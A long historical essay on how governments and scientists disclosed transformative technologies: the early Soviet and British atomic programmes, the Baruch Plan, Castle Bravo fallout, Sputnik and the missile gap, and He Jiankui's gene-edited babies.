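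Kurchatov and his chief designer chose the American plutonium design because it was the quickest route to a bomb. *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons*, a government resolution of June 1946 (Wilson Center Digital Archive), specified a first bomb similar to the one the Americans had tested in New Mexico. Kurchatov had originally promised results by 1947, so the August 1949 test was late by Soviet standards, though Americans thought it alarmingly early. The best estimates are that Soviet scientists could have tested a bomb without espionage by 1951 or 1952.

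Holloway found that Soviet scientists felt little of the moral unease that troubled some American scientists. The Soviet scientists thought the Americans bore the real responsibility because they had built the bomb first and used it. Kapitsa did leave the Special Committee, but his complaint to Stalin was about Beria, whom he compared to a conductor who could wave the baton but not read the score.

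The Interim Committee, which had rejected a demonstration of the bomb, eventually recommended telling Stalin something about it before it was used. At Potsdam in July 1945, Truman mentioned only a weapon of unusual destructive force. He remembered Stalin hoping that the Americans would use it on Japan, but the British foreign secretary remembered a thank-you and Stalin's interpreter only a nod. Holloway began his research sympathetic to the physicist Niels Bohr, who had wanted early openness with Moscow, but ended it convinced that Stalin would have wanted a bomb regardless. He still thinks a franker statement might have spared the United States and the Soviet Union some of the bitterness. He told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that they held no substantive discussion of the bomb between Hiroshima and June 1946.

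### Britain builds its own

Britain had a formal share in the American project. Under the secret Quebec Agreement of August 1943, neither country could use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Churchill gave Britain's consent on 1 July 1945 by initialling a minute. According to the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*, he never took the question to his Cabinet and had refused even to let the ministers for the armed services know about the project. Most British ministers thus learned of the bomb much as the public did. In October 1945 an MP asked for the agreement to be published so that Parliament could decide whether to ratify it (Hansard, 1945). Churchill released the text in 1954.

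Clement Attlee became prime minister on 26 July 1945. According to the British Academy's *Chronology*, he wrote in a memorandum of 28 August that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was one "on another great city". He also pressed Truman for cooperation and international control, with little success. In August 1946 the US Atomic Energy Act made it illegal to share nuclear information even with allies. Brown notes that the Americans regarded the Act as superseding all the wartime agreements.

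Britain already wanted its own bomb before the Act left it with few alternatives. In November 1945 Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told Parliament that he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody contradicted him. The next month, ministers authorised a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale.

The main objection was cost. In October 1946 Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor, and Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, argued that the country could not afford £30 to £40 million for a uranium enrichment plant. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, overruled them, saying, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." The remark is not in the minutes, but an official who was there recalled it for the BBC in 1982.

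Attlee settled the question of whether to build a British bomb on 8 January 1947, in a new committee called GEN 163. It consisted of himself and five other ministers and never met again. Dalton and Cripps were not on it, and they were left out deliberately, according to *What's the Context?* (2022), a British government history blog. In the blog's account, the strategic case for the decision was that NATO was still more than two years away and a bomb would take about five years to build.

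Parliament learned that Britain was developing atomic weapons on 12 May 1948, when an MP asked about progress on modern weapons. The defence minister, A. V. Alexander, answered that "all types of modern weapons, including atomic weapons, are being developed." When asked for more detail, he said that giving it would not be in the public interest, and the exchange in Hansard (1948) ends there. Attlee's government hid the programme's £100 million budget so well that Churchill was amazed when he returned to office in 1951. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952. The government had presented Parliament with a fait accompli, as had earlier been done to the government itself, and few people objected.

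### The attempt at international control

While these programmes got under way, diplomats tried to make them unnecessary. The most thorough plan came from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, with Robert Oppenheimer leading its consultants. In their report of March 1946, they argued that inspectors alone could not stop a country from cheating. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes their proposal for a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and carry out all dangerous atomic work itself, leaving power stations and ordinary research to states. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no single country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs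 and factories in stages, once the authority existed.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan at the UN, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to just deliver other people's ideas. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had deliberately omitted penalties because they might have implied distrust of Moscow. Baruch added them, and in his speech of 14 June 1946 he promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" (text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*). No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. OSTI's *International Control* treats enforcement as his one major change, but Zaidi and Dafoe point to others. He returned mining and refining to private industry, and he made a survey of Soviet resources an early step, before the United States had to give up anything comparable.

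Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and, within three months, destroy the existing ones, all of which were American. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

The two sides then argued until December. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, in which Holloway examines cables from Stalin's files, shows that Moscow was not entirely rigid. In October one of its scientific advisers warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but within the framework of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of the year the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to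 none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

The Baruch Plan may have failed because it was badly designed. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained at the time that it required the Soviet Union to reveal its only two bargaining cards, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, before the Americans decided whether to continue. Several recent writers on AI policy have drawn a similar lesson. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Baruch's fight over the veto also looks like a mistake, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been war, whatever the voting rules. The United States never formally offered Moscow the milder Acheson-Lilienthal version, so no one knows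 whether it would have succeeded.

The other explanation, which has stronger evidence, is that the two governments wanted incompatible things. Stalin had begun his crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused to surrender existing weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build any. Many American officials also expected their monopoly to last for years. The deeper difficulty, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, is that any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. They judge that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, though they warn that historians know much more about the American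 side than the Soviet one. A fairer plan might have made the quarrel less bitter, but Stalin seems unlikely to have accepted one before he had a bomb.

### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. Within days, an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters, and analysis showed that the dust came from an atomic explosion. Truman announced the test on 23 September, so the public learned of it from the Soviet Union's main rival. The official Soviet reply suggested that foreigners had noticed large-scale blasting for construction work, and falsely claimed that the country had possessed the atomic weapon since 1947.

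Truman said his government had always expected a Soviet atomic explosion, but it had not expected one so soon. According to a joke in wartime Washington, the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. In 1948 General Groves wrote that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and skills to come close to matching the Manhattan Project, and he also believed it lacked good uranium.

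The United States responded to the Soviet test by deciding to build a more powerful bomb. The physicist Edward Teller had long argued for a hydrogen bomb, which would get much of its energy from fusing light atoms and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against a crash programme to build it. The debate was almost entirely secret until November, when Senator Edwin Johnson, co-sponsor of the failed May-Johnson bill, let the project slip on television. Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would go ahead, about four months after he had announced the Soviet test. The hydrogen bomb had advocates before that test, which mostly made the decision more urgent.

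Neither side felt safer. Carnegie Quarterly reports Holloway's view that the Soviet test increased American anxiety before the Soviet Union had a significant atomic force. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear one in August 1953. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the number of bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

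### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of about six megatons, but it reached fifteen because a form of lithium in the fuel that they had expected to do almost nothing took part in the reaction. Radioactive coral dust fell on inhabited islands to the east, and the US authorities took two days or more to evacuate the islanders. On 11 March the Atomic Energy Commission said that a "routine atomic test" had exposed some people to radioactivity and that all were well.

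The dust had also fallen on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, outside the danger zone the Americans had announced. All 23 men aboard developed radiation sickness. They reached their home port on 14 March, and the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* broke the story two days later. (The British Academy dates the return to 22 March, which is too late to fit the newspaper report.) Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, suggested that the boat must have been inside the zone. He also told a questioner who asked how powerful a hydrogen bomb could be that one could destroy any city. The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September.

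Inspectors with Geiger counters found contaminated tuna in Japanese markets, and the price of fish collapsed. In May 1954, residents of Suginami, a Tokyo district with active housewives' reading groups, began a petition against hydrogen bombs. By August 1955, it and similar petitions had collected more than 30 million signatures in a country of about 90 million people. On 2 April 1954, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on tests until governments could agree on disarmament, the first such proposal from a head of government.

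Negotiations on limiting nuclear tests began in 1955 in the UN Disarmament Commission, according to the National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?*. The three nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed. Inspection was again the main obstacle, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and the Soviet Union would not admit as many inspectors as the United States wanted. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but permitting them underground. Each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory, much as the United States had detected the first Soviet test in 1949.

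### Why fallout mobilised people

The bombs dropped on Japan had killed far more people than Castle Bravo, yet the largest protests followed Bravo. In Japan, this was partly because the American occupation, which ended only in 1952, had restricted what the Japanese could publish about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The *Lucky Dragon* incident gave people an occasion to talk about Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Bravo together.

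Elsewhere the circumstances of the harm probably mattered more. In 1945 Americans could weigh the victims against the end of a war, but the fishermen were citizens of a friendly country who fell ill while working in peacetime. Fallout also reached people who had assumed that nuclear weapons were a matter for governments. Radioactive strontium from the tests turned up in milk, and from 1958 scientists in St Louis collected baby teeth to measure it. The risk was invisible, involuntary and borne partly by the unborn, much like the hazards that people dreaded in the studies by Slovic and colleagues. This time officials also had no account prepared. The news came from a port and a newspaper, and the first official statements were soon discredited.

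Protesters also had a simple demand. A citizen in 1946 who wanted international control had to have a view on uranium mines and the Security Council veto, but "stop the tests" needed no explanation, and each new test renewed the demand. In Britain, Alexander's admission in 1948 caused no public outcry, but in April 1958, two months after the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament held its first public meeting, 4,000 people set out from London to march to the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. The march cannot be attributed to fallout alone, because Britain had by then tested its own hydrogen bomb, and fear of the weapon was hard to separate from fear of fallout.

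The protests' contribution to the treaty is also uncertain. They kept nuclear testing on the agenda for nine years, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and the treaty restricted their weapons programmes relatively little. The United States moved its tests underground and carried out more of them after 1963 than before, while the mass movement against testing faded.

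## Sputnik, 1957 to 1958

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It was an 83-kilogram metal sphere with a radio transmitter inside. Americans learned of it from the Soviet news agency, which announced the launch that evening, Washington time, whereas their own president had told them about the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949. Within a year the United States had a civilian space agency and a law putting federal money into science teaching. It also had a growing political quarrel over a Soviet lead in missiles that later proved not to exist.

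### What was secret and what was not

The public had more warning of Sputnik than of the atomic bomb, because the American and Soviet governments had both announced plans for a satellite two years earlier. Nearly 70 countries took part in the International Geophysical Year, a joint study of the earth that ran from July 1957 to December 1958, and in 1954 its organisers had called for satellites. The White House announced an American one in July 1955, and Soviet officials announced theirs soon afterwards. In the summer of 1957 a Soviet scientist told the Soviet press to expect a launch "in the next few months", and on 30 September another told a conference in Washington that it was imminent. But few Americans were paying attention, and six months before the launch half of the country had never heard of an earth satellite.

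American intelligence officials had been following Soviet progress toward a satellite. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), an article in the CIA's own journal, traces the agency's warnings. In December 1955 the CIA estimated that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 it said they could do so that year. Its analysts saw signs of launch preparations from April, but they could not tell whether the rocket would carry a satellite or test a missile. A later CIA review acknowledged that the agency had never predicted a launch in 1957 and had said only that one was possible.

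Americans were surprised that the Soviets came first, and with a satellite so much heavier than the 1.6-kilogram one they planned to launch first themselves. They had assumed that they would win, and they probably could have. In September 1956 an Army rocket climbed high enough to launch a satellite, but the Army had warned its designer, Wernher von Braun, not to put one in the nose. The Eisenhower administration had given the job to the Navy's Vanguard, a new and unfinished rocket, to keep the scientific project apart from the missile programmes. It did so even though Nelson Rockefeller, then a presidential assistant, had warned in May 1955 that the satellite was "a race that we cannot afford to lose".

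Both sides did keep one important secret. Moscow hid how few long-range missiles it had, and Washington hid how much it knew about them.

### How worried the public was

According to the traditional account, Sputnik terrified Americans. Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, calls the mood "hysteria" in his essay *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* and compares the effect on public opinion to that of Pearl Harbor. Ryan and Keeley also write that "Americans panicked", but neither source supports the claim with a poll.

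The polls suggest a calmer public reaction. *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958) reports many of them. It is the record of a meeting on 15 and 16 October 1958 at which the social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed the evidence. The record gives no sample sizes and few dates, and several of the polls were local.

| Pollster | Where | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
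| Gallup | Washington and Chicago | 50% thought Sputnik a blow to American prestige; 60% expected the United States to make the next great advance |
| Minneapolis Star and Tribune | Minnesota | 65% thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days |
| Opinion Research Corporation | Not stated | 13% thought the country dangerously behind, 36% behind but able to catch up, 46% at least level |
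| Sidney Hollander Associates | Baltimore | 54% had no idea how the Russians had done it |

Michael noted that the New York Times gave the launch a rare three-row headline, while the Milwaukee Sentinel ran a short article on page three. He thought most Americans' reaction was closer to the Sentinel's. He distinguished the public from policy makers in Washington and from the "issue-makers" of the press. If there was any trauma, he said, "it occurred in Washington and not among the general public." Policy makers had judged the public mood by the volume of news coverage, and had then said and done things that produced more coverage.

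A survey by the pollster Claude Robinson also suggests that the public was calm. *Eisenhower for Our Time*, a 2024 study of the president's decisions, reports that 95% of Robinson's respondents knew of Sputnik, 40% had dismissed it without serious thought, and 80% thought the United States was at least even with the Soviet Union or would soon catch up. But the public was not indifferent, since half of Gallup's respondents in two big cities saw Sputnik as a blow to their country's prestige.

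Robinson's surveys also missed the worst weeks, because he polled people in the days after Sputnik and then added data only after the first American satellite. On 3 November the Soviets launched Sputnik 2, which weighed 508 kilograms and carried a dog. On 6 December, in front of television cameras, Vanguard rose about a metre, fell back and exploded. According to American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik*, Gallup soon found that half of Americans were convinced the Soviets led in missiles. By early 1958 more than a third believed that Soviet rockets could wipe out most American cities within hours.

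Most historians who have looked at this evidence now reject the idea of instant panic. Michael Neufeld, a curator at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, said in *Sputnik Launch 60 Years Ago Was Slow to Resonate With Americans* (2017) that early concern was low, many people admired the Soviet achievement, and the public cared more about the fight over school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas. Launius, who has changed his mind, said in Scientific American's *Sputnik Moments* (2017) that nobody was "running around with their hair on fire" in October, and that concern grew after Sputnik 2 and the Vanguard explosion.

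Yanek Mieczkowski, whose *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment* (2013) defends the president, goes further and blames the crisis on "elite voices", chiefly politicians and journalists. Walter McDougall had already pointed to the press. The title of his chapter on the aftermath includes the words "Media Riot", and he compared reporters to a rookie professor who keeps one chapter ahead of the class. The alarm was probably felt mainly in Washington and at the newspapers in October, and by a good part of the public by the winter.

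The episode gave commentators the phrase "Sputnik moment", which they apply whenever a foreign country reaches a technological milestone, as they did with the Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. *Bad Idea*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that people who use the phrase nearly always misunderstand the original episode.

### Why Eisenhower could not reassure people

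Eisenhower faced 245 reporters on 9 October, and the next day's coverage was bad. He had told them the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota", but admitted that he wished the United States were further ahead with missiles and that the Soviets had probably gained a psychological advantage around the world.

Eisenhower's confidence rested partly on photographs. American U-2 spy planes had been flying over the Soviet Union at about 21 kilometres since 1956, and their pictures showed that the Soviets were still testing intercontinental missiles and had made no preparations to deploy them. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, advised Eisenhower to tell the public that the United States could take such pictures. Eisenhower refused because the flights violated Soviet airspace and he did not want to lose them. According to American Heritage, he also feared provoking Moscow into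 spending more on arms. He wrote to a friend that he could not mention things that would "do much to allay the fears of our own people."

Other secrets harmed Eisenhower. On 21 October the magazine *Aviation Week* disclosed that American radar stations in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile tests for two years. Its editor, Robert Hotz, was furious that the government had kept this from the people most affected. Wilkinson's *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* lists this gap between what officials knew and what the public knew among the main causes of the fear. Eisenhower was asking Americans to trust him on missiles just as they discovered how much he had not told them. Clifford Furnas, a former assistant secretary of defence, later told a House subcommittee that the extreme secrecy about American missiles had been unnecessary and that more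 openness would have raised confidence.

The few people in Congress who had received warnings were not much help. Senator Richard Russell, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, told a journalist that the CIA had kept senior members fully informed, but he also said publicly that the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon". William Minshall, an Ohio congressman who had almost certainly not received the briefings, accused the CIA of not paying attention.

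Many people also stood to gain from alarm. Two Democratic senators, Stuart Symington and Lyndon Johnson, wanted their party's nomination for president in 1960. Symington blamed Eisenhower's budget cuts within hours of the launch, and Johnson opened hearings on 25 November. Von Braun was showing the incoming defence secretary around the Army's rocket centre when the news arrived, and he begged for permission to launch a satellite within sixty days. The armed services were competing for missile programmes, defence firms wanted contracts and scientists wanted research grants. Some of them may still have been sincere. Those without access to the U-2 pictures had reason to worry, since a rocket that could lift Sputnik could plausibly carry a warhead to Chicago.

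Robert Divine, quoted in *Eisenhower for Our Time*, judged that Eisenhower was right to refuse hasty measures but failed at "convincing the American people that all was well". The criticism seems a little harsh because Eisenhower's best argument was classified, though he could have spoken more clearly on 9 October and had ignored years of advice about prestige.

### New agencies and more money

Eisenhower yielded to pressure slowly. In a televised speech on 7 November, he announced that James Killian, the president of MIT, would become his science adviser, and he created a new Pentagon post to oversee all missile development. The next day the Army received its order to prepare a satellite launch. It put Explorer 1 into orbit twelve weeks later, on 31 January 1958.

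In February, the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to run all military space projects and stop the services from competing with one another. Eisenhower at first wanted to leave all space work with the military. When a Republican senator spoke up for a moon probe, Eisenhower answered, "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!" Senators were meanwhile introducing rival plans for space, one of which would have given it to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

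Killian and the other science advisers changed Eisenhower's mind. On 5 March they proposed building a civilian agency out of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a small and respected research body founded in 1915. Eisenhower sent the plan to Congress on 2 April and signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July. NASA opened on 1 October 1958, three days short of a year after Sputnik. The process was fast partly because the committee already existed and needed only a larger mission.

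Military spending rose by less than the alarmists wanted. On the day of Eisenhower's November speech, his National Security Council had discussed the Gaither Report, by a panel he had asked to study fallout shelters. The panel went well beyond that brief and recommended raising the planned number of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600, along with other measures, at a total cost of $3 billion to $5 billion a year for five years. According to American Heritage, its members did not know about the U-2 evidence. Someone leaked the report, and in December the Washington Post reported that the panel saw the country in the gravest danger in its history. Eisenhower conceded about $2 billion, when the military budget was somewhat over $40 billion.

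The moon landings were not part of the response to Sputnik. Neufeld attributes them to John F. Kennedy, who wanted a quick way to upstage the Soviets after the failed invasion of Cuba in April 1961.

### The education bill

The clearest case of someone using the opening is an education law. In the years before Sputnik, the Senate had passed several bills for federal aid to education, but all of them had failed in the House of Representatives. Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee responsible, gave his account of the obstacles in the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), an interview in which he enjoys settling scores. He said the US Chamber of Commerce led the opposition and relied on its own three Rs, "Reds, race, and religion". Someone would propose an amendment against racial discrimination, or ask whether Catholic schools would get money,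 and the bill would fail.

After the launch McClure wrote a memo to his chairman, Lister Hill of Alabama, arguing that Hill could now present aid to education as a matter of defence. (The Senate's website, as quoted by STS Infrastructures, dates the memo to the day of the launch, but McClure's own timetable suggests the middle of November.) McClure also came up with the title, the National Defense Education Act. He called it "God-awful" and thought defence had nothing to do with the purpose of education, but he said the title worked because it was hard to attack.

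The U.S. Senate's *Stewart E. McClure*, an introduction to his interviews, describes him as repackaging a bill that Congress was already considering, but by his own account he helped write a new one. The old bills had mainly dealt with school buildings and teachers' pay. McClure and three colleagues spent about a month asking scientific societies, engineers and language teachers what they needed, then drafted the new bill with Carl Elliott, who chaired the House education subcommittee. They already had a long-standing goal, a friendly chairman in each chamber and many contacts before they worked out the details of the proposal.

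The administration was closer to ready. Marion Folsom, the secretary responsible for education, recalled that he and Eisenhower had turned to maths and science teaching before Sputnik because they thought a bill for classrooms could not pass. Eisenhower sent Congress a four-year, $1.6 billion programme on 27 January 1958. The two bills were similar, and McClure suspected that officials had followed his staff around Washington and talked to the same people. The committee combined the bills.

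McClure stage-managed the hearings, recruiting eminent scientists as witnesses. If an opponent mentioned socialism, he said, "we had Edward Teller and the Hydrogen Bomb to clobber them with!" In the House, the dispute narrowed to one provision, for 10,000 federal scholarships a year. Members removed it and moved the $120 million into student loans, after which the rest of the bill passed easily. McClure believed Elliott had planned this and had included the scholarships to give opponents something to defeat. Eisenhower signed the act on 2 September 1958.

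McClure remembered the public "fretting in the streets" when he saw his chance. The early polls don't support his memory, but headlines persuaded members of Congress that voters were upset, and that belief was enough to open the policy window. As the Senate committee was finishing, a Republican aide suggested a loyalty oath for professors who took the money, apparently to impress Senator Barry Goldwater. Hill agreed, expecting to remove it later, and universities protested until Congress did away with it.

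### The missile gap

The biggest mistake from the alarm was the "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Gaither panel assumed that the Soviets already led, and warned that by 1959 their missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the belief by telling the New York Times that the United States obviously had no intercontinental missile, or it would have launched its own satellite.

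Sputnik's weight misled people most. Soviet engineers built huge rockets because they had not learned to make instruments, alloys and warheads as light as the American ones. Soviet guidance was also poor, so a rocket that could reach orbit might still miss a city. In December 1957 Killian told Eisenhower that the United States was probably behind. He said this was because it had started later, "not because of inferior technology", and that its progress was impressive.

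These judgements stayed inside the government while the missile gap became an issue in the 1960 election, which Kennedy won. Even the U-2 photographs did not settle the question. Once the flights became public, the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop pointed out that the planes had photographed only parts of the Soviet Union.

### Allies and the precedent in orbit

American alarm affected both allied countries and the Soviet Union. The U.S. Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957), finished less than two weeks after the launch, found allied countries worried about the military balance and concluded that this was partly because of the near-hysteria they could see in the United States. Khrushchev's son later said that Soviet leaders had regarded the first satellite as a "scientific amusement". But according to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided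 Space Race* (2007), the outcry in the American press convinced them to press on with Sputnik 2.

Some of the damage to American prestige lasted. The U.S. Information Agency's *Impact of US and Soviet Space Programs on World Opinion* (1959) reported that most regions regarded the space race as roughly even. Western Europeans still thought American science was better overall, but Indians seemed to have decided that the Soviet Union led the world. The agency did not expect people to go back to assuming that the United States had an easy lead.

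In one respect Sputnik helped the United States. Nobody had settled how high a country's airspace reached, and Eisenhower wanted to replace the U-2 with satellites that could photograph the Soviet Union legally. That was one reason he wanted a peaceful scientific satellite to go first. Sputnik then crossed dozens of borders several times a day, and according to a NASA history, no government protested. On 8 October Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", by establishing freedom of passage in space. Eisenhower asked about progress on the reconnaissance satellite. The next day, when a reporter asked about spying from orbit, he replied that there was nothing to fear for the moment.

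By launching Sputnik, the Soviet Union created something like a diplomatic fait accompli, which other countries accepted by not objecting. By the summer of 1961, American satellites had photographed the whole of the Soviet Union, and the pictures showed that the missile gap favored the United States.

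## The gene-edited babies, 2018

Governments ordered the atomic bomb and Sputnik, but in biology a small team can develop a transformative technology on its own and disclose it afterwards. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born near Edinburgh in July 1996. Scientists at the Roslin Institute kept her birth quiet for seven months while they prepared a patent application and a scientific paper. A newspaper broke the story on 23 February 1997, a few days before the scientific paper was due. On 4 March, President Bill Clinton barred federal money from human cloning. Dozens of countries later banned cloning babies, though the US Congress never did. These bans were fairly easy to pass because nobody could yet clone a human and few people wanted to.

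By the early 2000s, fairly clear rules in many countries allowed scientists to experiment on embryos in the laboratory for up to 14 days but not to use an altered embryo to start a pregnancy. China adopted both rules in its 2003 guidelines, according to Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*.

The boundary came under pressure after 2012, when researchers turned CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, into a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point. In 2015 a team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou used it on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December the organisers of an international summit said that nobody should yet make a baby this way. Congress reacted with a clause in its spending bill that stopped the Food and Drug Administration from reviewing applications for such trials, according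 to an interview published by Scholastica. But in February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials "might be permitted" one day, under strict criteria, which readers could take as a distant prospect or as an invitation.

### What He Jiankui did

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen who had a sequencing company and was little known abroad. He used CRISPR to disable a gene called CCR5 in embryos. HIV enters immune cells through the protein this gene encodes, and people born without working copies of the gene are highly resistant to the virus.

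The gene editing in He Jiankui's trial was meant to protect children from catching HIV later in life. Their fathers had HIV, but a routine procedure called sperm washing already prevented them from infecting the children. Because there are much simpler ways to avoid catching HIV later, critics saw almost no medical benefit to weigh against the risk.

In his unpublished manuscript, He Jiankui claimed that his team had reproduced the natural protective mutation, in which 32 letters of DNA are missing from the gene. His own data contradict this. MIT Technology Review's *China's CRISPR babies* (2019), which printed excerpts with comments from four experts, explains that the cuts created new variants of the gene that might or might not block HIV. Fyodor Urnov, a genome-editing scientist at Berkeley, called the claim to have reproduced the mutation "a deliberate falsehood". One twin had changes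 in both copies of the gene, but the other had changes in only one and so had partial resistance at best. The team could have tested the new variants by freezing the embryos, making the same edits in immune cells and exposing those cells to the virus, but it did not.

The data also suggest mosaicism, meaning different cells in the same body carry different edits, or none. Some of the girls' cells may therefore lack the intended change, and others may have harmful changes elsewhere in their DNA. The team looked for such changes before the pregnancy, but it could test only cells removed from the embryos, and those cells never became part of the girls.

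Eight couples enrolled and one withdrew. In *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'*, an investigation for the journal *Science*, Cohen (2019) reports that at the first consent meeting, in June 2017, He and a colleague took two couples through the forms in 50 minutes. One form said the technique might produce a baby "naturally immunized against AIDS". He later said that each volunteer had spent two hours with a member of his team and then more than an hour with him. The couples' situation may matter more than the length of these conversations, because Chinese rules kept people with HIV out of fertility clinics and the trial may have been their only chance of fertility treatment. Investigators later found that other people had taken blood tests in the volunteers' place to get round the rule.

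### The people who knew

Ryan Ferrell, an American public relations specialist whom He hired, listed about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected what was happening. Some objected strongly. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor who had helped write the National Academies report, spent up to 45 minutes telling He why the plan was wrong and assumed he had dissuaded him, but the trial was already well under way. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He's company, warned that the experiment put a child's health at risk. When He told him about the pregnancy, Mello replied that he would "rather not be kept in the loop on this."

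Stephen Quake of Stanford, He Jiankui's former supervisor, says he discouraged the project but replied to news of the pregnancy with "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Yu Jun, a prominent Chinese geneticist, sat in on the consent meeting but told Cohen he had been chatting about something else. "If it's not my business, I pay very little attention," he said.

None of them made the experiment public. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, reports that some defended their silence by saying they had been unsure what He intended. He had given them reason for doubt. In early 2017 he told a meeting in California that creating gene-edited humans before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible", but five weeks later he applied to a hospital for ethical approval to do so.

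### A managed disclosure that failed

He Jiankui, like General Groves, had prepared his publicity in advance. The twins were born in October 2018, and he and Ferrell intended to announce the births a month or two after the second international summit on genome editing, which was to open in Hong Kong on 27 November. They planned a paper in a leading journal, an exclusive report by the Associated Press and a series of videos. He had also commissioned an opinion poll. He submitted the paper to *Nature* about a week before the summit and gave copies to the Associated Press, which showed them in confidence to at least three American scientists.

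He Jiankui's plan failed because he tried to follow the journal's rules. MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) reports that *Nature* requires authors to register human trials publicly, so on 8 November he entered the trial in a Chinese registry, with genetic data on the twins. Antonio Regalado, a reporter for the same magazine, found the entry. His story, *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018), appeared on the morning of 26 November, Hong Kong time. Regalado reported pregnancies but could not confirm whether any baby had been born. Within three hours the Associated Press had published its own report, and He Jiankui released five unfinished videos.

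In one of them, quoted by Cheng (2019) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he said the girls had arrived "as healthy as any other babies". Reporters in August 1945 had little to go on except what the Manhattan Project gave them, but those covering He had the registry documents and could ask for comment from dozens of the world's experts on the subject, who were flying to Hong Kong.

A better-timed announcement would probably not have protected He Jiankui from criticism. Kiran Musunuru, one of the scientists who read the manuscript in confidence, was aghast at the data several days before the story broke, and the Associated Press report would presumably have included his reaction whenever it came out. He Jiankui seems to have expected praise. He met Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of CRISPR and one of the summit's organisers, a few hours after the news broke and asked her whether he should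 mention the babies in his talk at all.

### From condemnation to prison

An early item in Chinese state media hailed the project as a national success but was soon deleted. By the end of the next day, He Jiankui had almost no defenders in China. His university said it had not known about the work. The hospital named on his ethics approval said the signatures were probably forged, and more than 100 Chinese scientists signed a statement that called the research "crazy". *Nature* cancelled its review of the paper.

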